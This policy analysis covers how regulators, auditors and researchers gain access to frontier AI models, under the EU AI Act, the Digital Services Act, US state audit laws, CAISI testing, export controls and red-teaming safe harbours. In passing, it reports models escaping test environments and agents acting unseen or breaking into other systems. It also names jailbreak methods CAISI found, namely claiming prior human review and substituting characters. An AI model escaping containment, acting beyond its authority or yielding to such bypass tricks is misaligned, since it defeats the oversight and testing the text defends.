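The European Commission has been able to enforce these parts of the Act since 2 August 2026. Under *Article 92*, its AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the developer has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

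A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3 per cent would be €600 million.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can ask for source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and permission to inspect and modify the system while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This is much more than any laboratory is known to have offered an outside evaluator voluntarily.

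The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of evaluators' activity to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. This protects secret tests, but logs are one of the main ways to notice a stolen login or an attempt to copy weights. An evaluation with deep access and no logs would therefore need some other protection, such as a strict limit on outgoing data.

The regulation also covers vetting. The Commission normally selects experts through an open call, though it can appoint members of its scientific panel directly. Each expert declares their interests. The Commission checks their security and considers any ownership, management or staff they share with a developer, as well as contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer under evaluation can object to an expert, with reasons, but the Commission decides. It can dismiss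 an expert who loses their independence or fails to protect secrets.

Checking for contracts with developers is sensible, but the people who know most about evaluating advanced models have usually learned by working with the companies that make them. The regulation does not ban such people outright, though the Commission would have few experienced evaluators to choose from if it applied the test strictly.

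As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used its power to demand access. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions concerned external evaluations. On 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about models that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Companies have to report serious incidents, but she said they sometimes don't know what their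 own agents are doing. A regulator that depends on their reports would miss the same incidents, which is an argument for using the power to demand access.

The AI Office may also come to influence which evaluators companies choose. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and their financial and managerial independence from the developer. Experts from 19 organisations discussed the plan in July 2026. A public score would make it harder for a developer to pass off a friendly but weak evaluator as a good one. Like other reputation scores, it could put newcomers at a disadvantage.

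The European Commission is still asking what access embedded evaluators should have, who should grade them, and on what grounds a company may redact their reports. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on these questions in January 2027. OpenAI's agreements with its assessors have drawn the most criticism on these same points.

### A public authority that vets researchers

The EU already has a system in which a public authority vets researchers and they choose their own questions. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act applies to very large online platforms and search engines, such as Facebook and Google Search. It covers their data and not AI models as such, but it shows how a regulator could take vetting out of a company's hands. It works as follows:

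1. A researcher applies to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established makes the final decision. For many large American platforms, that country is Ireland.
2. The coordinator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the project's funding and can keep the data secure. The project must help people to understand systemic risks in the EU or measures against them, and must need the data it asks for. The researcher also promises to publish the results free of charge.
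3. If the application passes, the coordinator gives the person the status of "vetted researcher" for that project and sends the platform a reasoned request for the data.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for a change. It can do so only because it does not have the data, or because access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It has to propose an alternative.
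5. The coordinator decides on the proposed change within another 15 days. It can later end the access if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

This system addresses the complaint that companies choose their own critics. A platform cannot reject a researcher for being hostile, and it must submit any objections to someone who can overrule them. But Article 40 still excludes people who are not affiliated with a research organisation, as many company programmes do.

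The detailed rules for vetted researchers took effect only in October 2025. That December, the Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Article 40 has a separate provision for public data, under which qualifying researchers do not need a coordinator to vet them first. The fine therefore shows that the Commission will punish obstruction, but not how well vetting by coordinators works.

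| | EU Code of Practice | AI Act evaluation | Digital Services Act, Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the outsiders | The developer | The Commission | A national regulator |
| Who chooses the question | Mostly the developer and evaluator | The Commission | The researcher |
| What access they can get | "Adequate" access to models | Anything the evaluation needs, including weights | Data held by a platform |
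| What the company can object to | It decides what is adequate, under the AI Office's supervision | The independence or competence of an expert | The request, on two grounds |

A similar law for AI models would probably work well for chains of thought, older models and the results of probes. Applying it to weights would be much harder, because a developer could claim in nearly every case that access would endanger its trade secrets. The regulator would then need enough technical knowledge to decide whether an enclave or a supervised room would protect those secrets well enough.

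### Audit laws in American states

Illinois's law SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. A law of this kind obliges a developer to give an auditor access, but it does not give any particular researcher the right to be that auditor. California's auditor registry addresses the related problem of identifying who is qualified. Being listed would help an auditor win work, but would not by itself give them access to a laboratory's systems.

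Both approaches depend on the quality of the auditors. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers usually give access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They recommend a tiered accreditation programme and a body to audit the auditors, with the power to revoke accreditation. This body would be modelled on the one that oversees company accountants in the United States. Standard terms would stop a developer from seeking out the most lenient firm. Several of the contributors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for them, but the rules they propose could also put their own employers out of business.

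### Voluntary testing and standards

The US government tests unreleased models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

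Companies decide what to share under these agreements. Rozen and Godoy reported for Reuters that Anthropic gave CAISI unreleased models and documents about known weaknesses and safeguards, while Google DeepMind promised access to its proprietary models and data. In testing, CAISI found that someone could get round Anthropic's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters. CAISI also helped find a flaw in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

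CAISI has no permanent basis in law, and its leadership is open to political pressure. Tom's Hardware relays a report that officials worried about the ties of CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, to Anthropic, his former employer. The government pushed him out after four days, although he had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The conflict of interest was real, but officials were also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic at the time, which suggests that governments, like companies, might choose evaluators for convenience.

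Evaluators have written their own standard, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, which sets "minimum operating conditions" for external evaluations. Charnock and colleagues point out that it requires "sufficient technical access" to assess the subject of an evaluation but does not specify what access each kind of test needs. AEF-1 is probably most useful in negotiation, because an evaluator can refuse poor terms by citing a standard that its competitors also follow.

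The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader and weaker. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. A company that broke its promise would risk only embarrassment and the government's displeasure, though the events of June 2026 had shown that such displeasure could hurt a company.

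### Export controls and approval lists

US export controls restrict sharing certain technology with people from other countries, even inside the United States. If a company in California shows controlled technical information to a visiting Canadian researcher, this legally counts as an export to Canada. Whether the company needs a licence depends on the technology and the country. Information that anyone can obtain is generally exempt, so the controls affect open projects much less than proprietary laboratories.

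The US government has also tried to control weights directly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to many countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to the use of finished models, ordering Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic had released Fable 5 three days earlier. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that the company took both models offline for every customer to avoid the difficulties of blocking only foreign nationals.

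The government said that the technology was essential to national security and that adversaries might exploit a jailbreak. Officials had worried since the spring that Anthropic's Mythos models could find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government to express concern.

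Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, made the most specific objection: he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found only risks that other publicly available models, including Chinese ones, also presented. If he was right, the order did little to stop attackers, who could use another model, but stopped defenders from using Fable to repair their systems. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud backer, so its research was not independent, but the government published no evidence that would let outsiders check either side's claims.

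Nationality is also a poor substitute for vetting. The order would have let a malicious American keep access while shutting out staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, who test models for safety. But it let the government act quickly, because the department could issue it by letter without first deciding which foreigners were trustworthy.

Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reported that only about 20 administration-approved customers could use it at first. OpenAI described the government's role more mildly, saying it had shared the participants' names with the government. The company called the limit a short-term step towards wider release within weeks, and objected to making such a process the long-term default.

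The government restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after negotiations with Anthropic, according to Income Magazine's *Casa Albă îşi extinde controlul asupra accesului la cele mai avansate modele*, which relays a July CNBC report. Both cases were about who could use a model, and neither involved a request for weights or training pipeline access, so they are only indirect evidence of how the government would treat such a request.

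The US government has meanwhile built a more regular system. An executive order of June 2026 created a framework under which companies voluntarily let the government examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. A classified threshold determines which models it covers. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the government planned to exempt these models. But Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the framework while open-source developers were largely left out. An open project might therefore be exempt without knowing how much larger its next model could be before it lost the exemption.

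A related "trusted partner" programme lets selected companies use advanced models before the public can. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported in September 2026 that people outside the administration did not understand how the programme worked. The government has not published its criteria. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

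Governments, like companies, can reasonably keep some details of their checks secret, but that does not justify hiding the basic requirements or denying applicants an appeal. RUSI contrasts the American system with the EU's, where the government's powers are also extensive but are set out in a law anyone can read. Companies may hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" request from a government that has just taken a competitor's product off the market.

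### Testing without permission

Many researchers don't need special access because they study models that anyone can use, but a good test can look like an attack. To check whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, a researcher has to ask it, which may break the terms of service. The developer could then close the researcher's account or sue. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government agency report, listed legal liability among the three main risks of outside access, along with the loss of trade secrets and personal data.

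In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues propose that a developer promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for good-faith safety research that follows the developer's rules for disclosing flaws. Because a malicious user could also claim to be a researcher, they suggest that independent bodies such as universities could help vet people in advance, or that developers could offer a fair appeal after a suspension.

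Companies have adopted parts of this. OpenAI's appeal for suspended researchers is a limited version of the technical protection, though OpenAI judges the appeal itself. The EU Code goes further, as developers that sign it promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

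That promise appears in the passage on evaluators the developer has selected, so it may not cover someone who never applied. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* calls for robust safe harbours in later versions of the code. Brundage and colleagues want protection to depend on following established good practice, so that careless testers would still be liable for the damage they cause.

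A developer's promise also binds only the developer. If an AI agent breaks into another company's computers during a researcher's test, that company can still sue the researcher, and a prosecutor can still bring charges. Only legislation could protect the researcher from both, and it would have to avoid excusing real attacks.

A safe harbour protects researchers from punishment, which is all they need when they can already reach a model through a public interface. It cannot help someone who wants to read a closed model's activations or start a job on a training cluster, because the developer would still have to create an account, supply the computing time and decide what the person could take away. Extending the safe harbour to people who break in and copy weights would protect thieves as well as researchers. For access to weights and clusters, an outside researcher still needs the owner's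 permission or a public authority that can compel access.
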